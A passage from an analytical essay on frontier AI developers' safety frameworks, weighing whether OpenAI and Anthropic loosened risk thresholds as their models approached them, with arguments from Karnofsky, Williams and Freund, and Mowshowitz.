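Under the clause, a company that only has to be more careful than the least careful developer can lower its safeguards almost to that developer's level, and several companies could each do this while claiming that their own contribution to the overall risk was small. The requirement to acknowledge a change may also be easy to avoid, because elsewhere in the framework the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore influence an ordinary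 decision without any announcement.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributes the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in a framework that mostly dates from 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 1 September 2026 it classified Astra as Critical under the existing version.

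The new version does not appear to have come out by 5 December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It is unclear whether this is the same project. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers safeguards from training to release, but OpenAI was still using the 2025 grades for GPT-6.2 that month. When the new version appears, readers can check whether Astra would still be Critical under its wording and whether a Critical rating still requires as much of OpenAI.

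### Whether thresholds loosen as models approach

The charge that developers loosen thresholds when their models get close to them has four premises:

1. Developers have changed their frameworks so that the same model brings fewer duties.
2. They tend to do this when models are close.
3. They do it because models are close and the duties would be costly.
4. People are less safe as a result.

The first premise is true of several changes in the table. The second is true of most of Anthropic's changes but less true of OpenAI's removal of the persuasion category. The second premise is also weak evidence of bad faith, because people who apply a definition usually discover its faults when a model comes close to meeting it.

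Karnofsky partly concedes the third premise. He denies that a sudden rise in risk prompted version 3.0 and says it corrected design flaws, a change he had sought for about a year. One flaw he describes is that Anthropic expected to reach thresholds whose requirements it could not meet without pausing. Critics and defenders therefore agree on much of the cause of the change but disagree about whether it was a good reason. Someone who wanted the threshold to stop the company would see an expected pause as a sign that the threshold was working. Karnofsky wanted the policy to push companies to improve safeguards and to give regulators something to build on, and he never saw a unilateral pause as a core goal. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

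The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 did not weaken any safeguards already in place. The loss is in what Anthropic would have done later. That depends on whether it would have paused, which Williams and Freund already thought unlikely.

Defenders reply that companies wrote the early definitions before anyone knew how to test them. Anthropic's reliance on staff surveys for its junior researcher threshold supports this. Difficulty with testing explains why a company would drop an old threshold, but it doesn't explain why the new one should be higher. If testing had been the main problem, one would expect the new thresholds to be easier to test, and some to be lower than the old ones and others higher. But replacing a whole research staff is no easier to test than replacing one junior member, and it requires a much more capable AI.

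Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research is better evidence for the defence. Under the 2025 policy, crossing the comparable threshold would have required security against state attackers, so the company would have had a strong reason to deny having crossed it. The lighter duties that replaced this requirement may have made it easier for Anthropic to be candid, though they also mean that the admission obliged it to do less.

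Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed, even when it technically has not. He wants them to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count. Karnofsky objects that rigid promises can lead people to follow the letter of a rule at the expense of more important safety work. A developer could address much of both concerns by judging models already in training under the old wording and applying the new wording only to later ones. Anthropic's new wording on novel weapons, by contrast, took effect two days before Claude Opus 4.8 came out.
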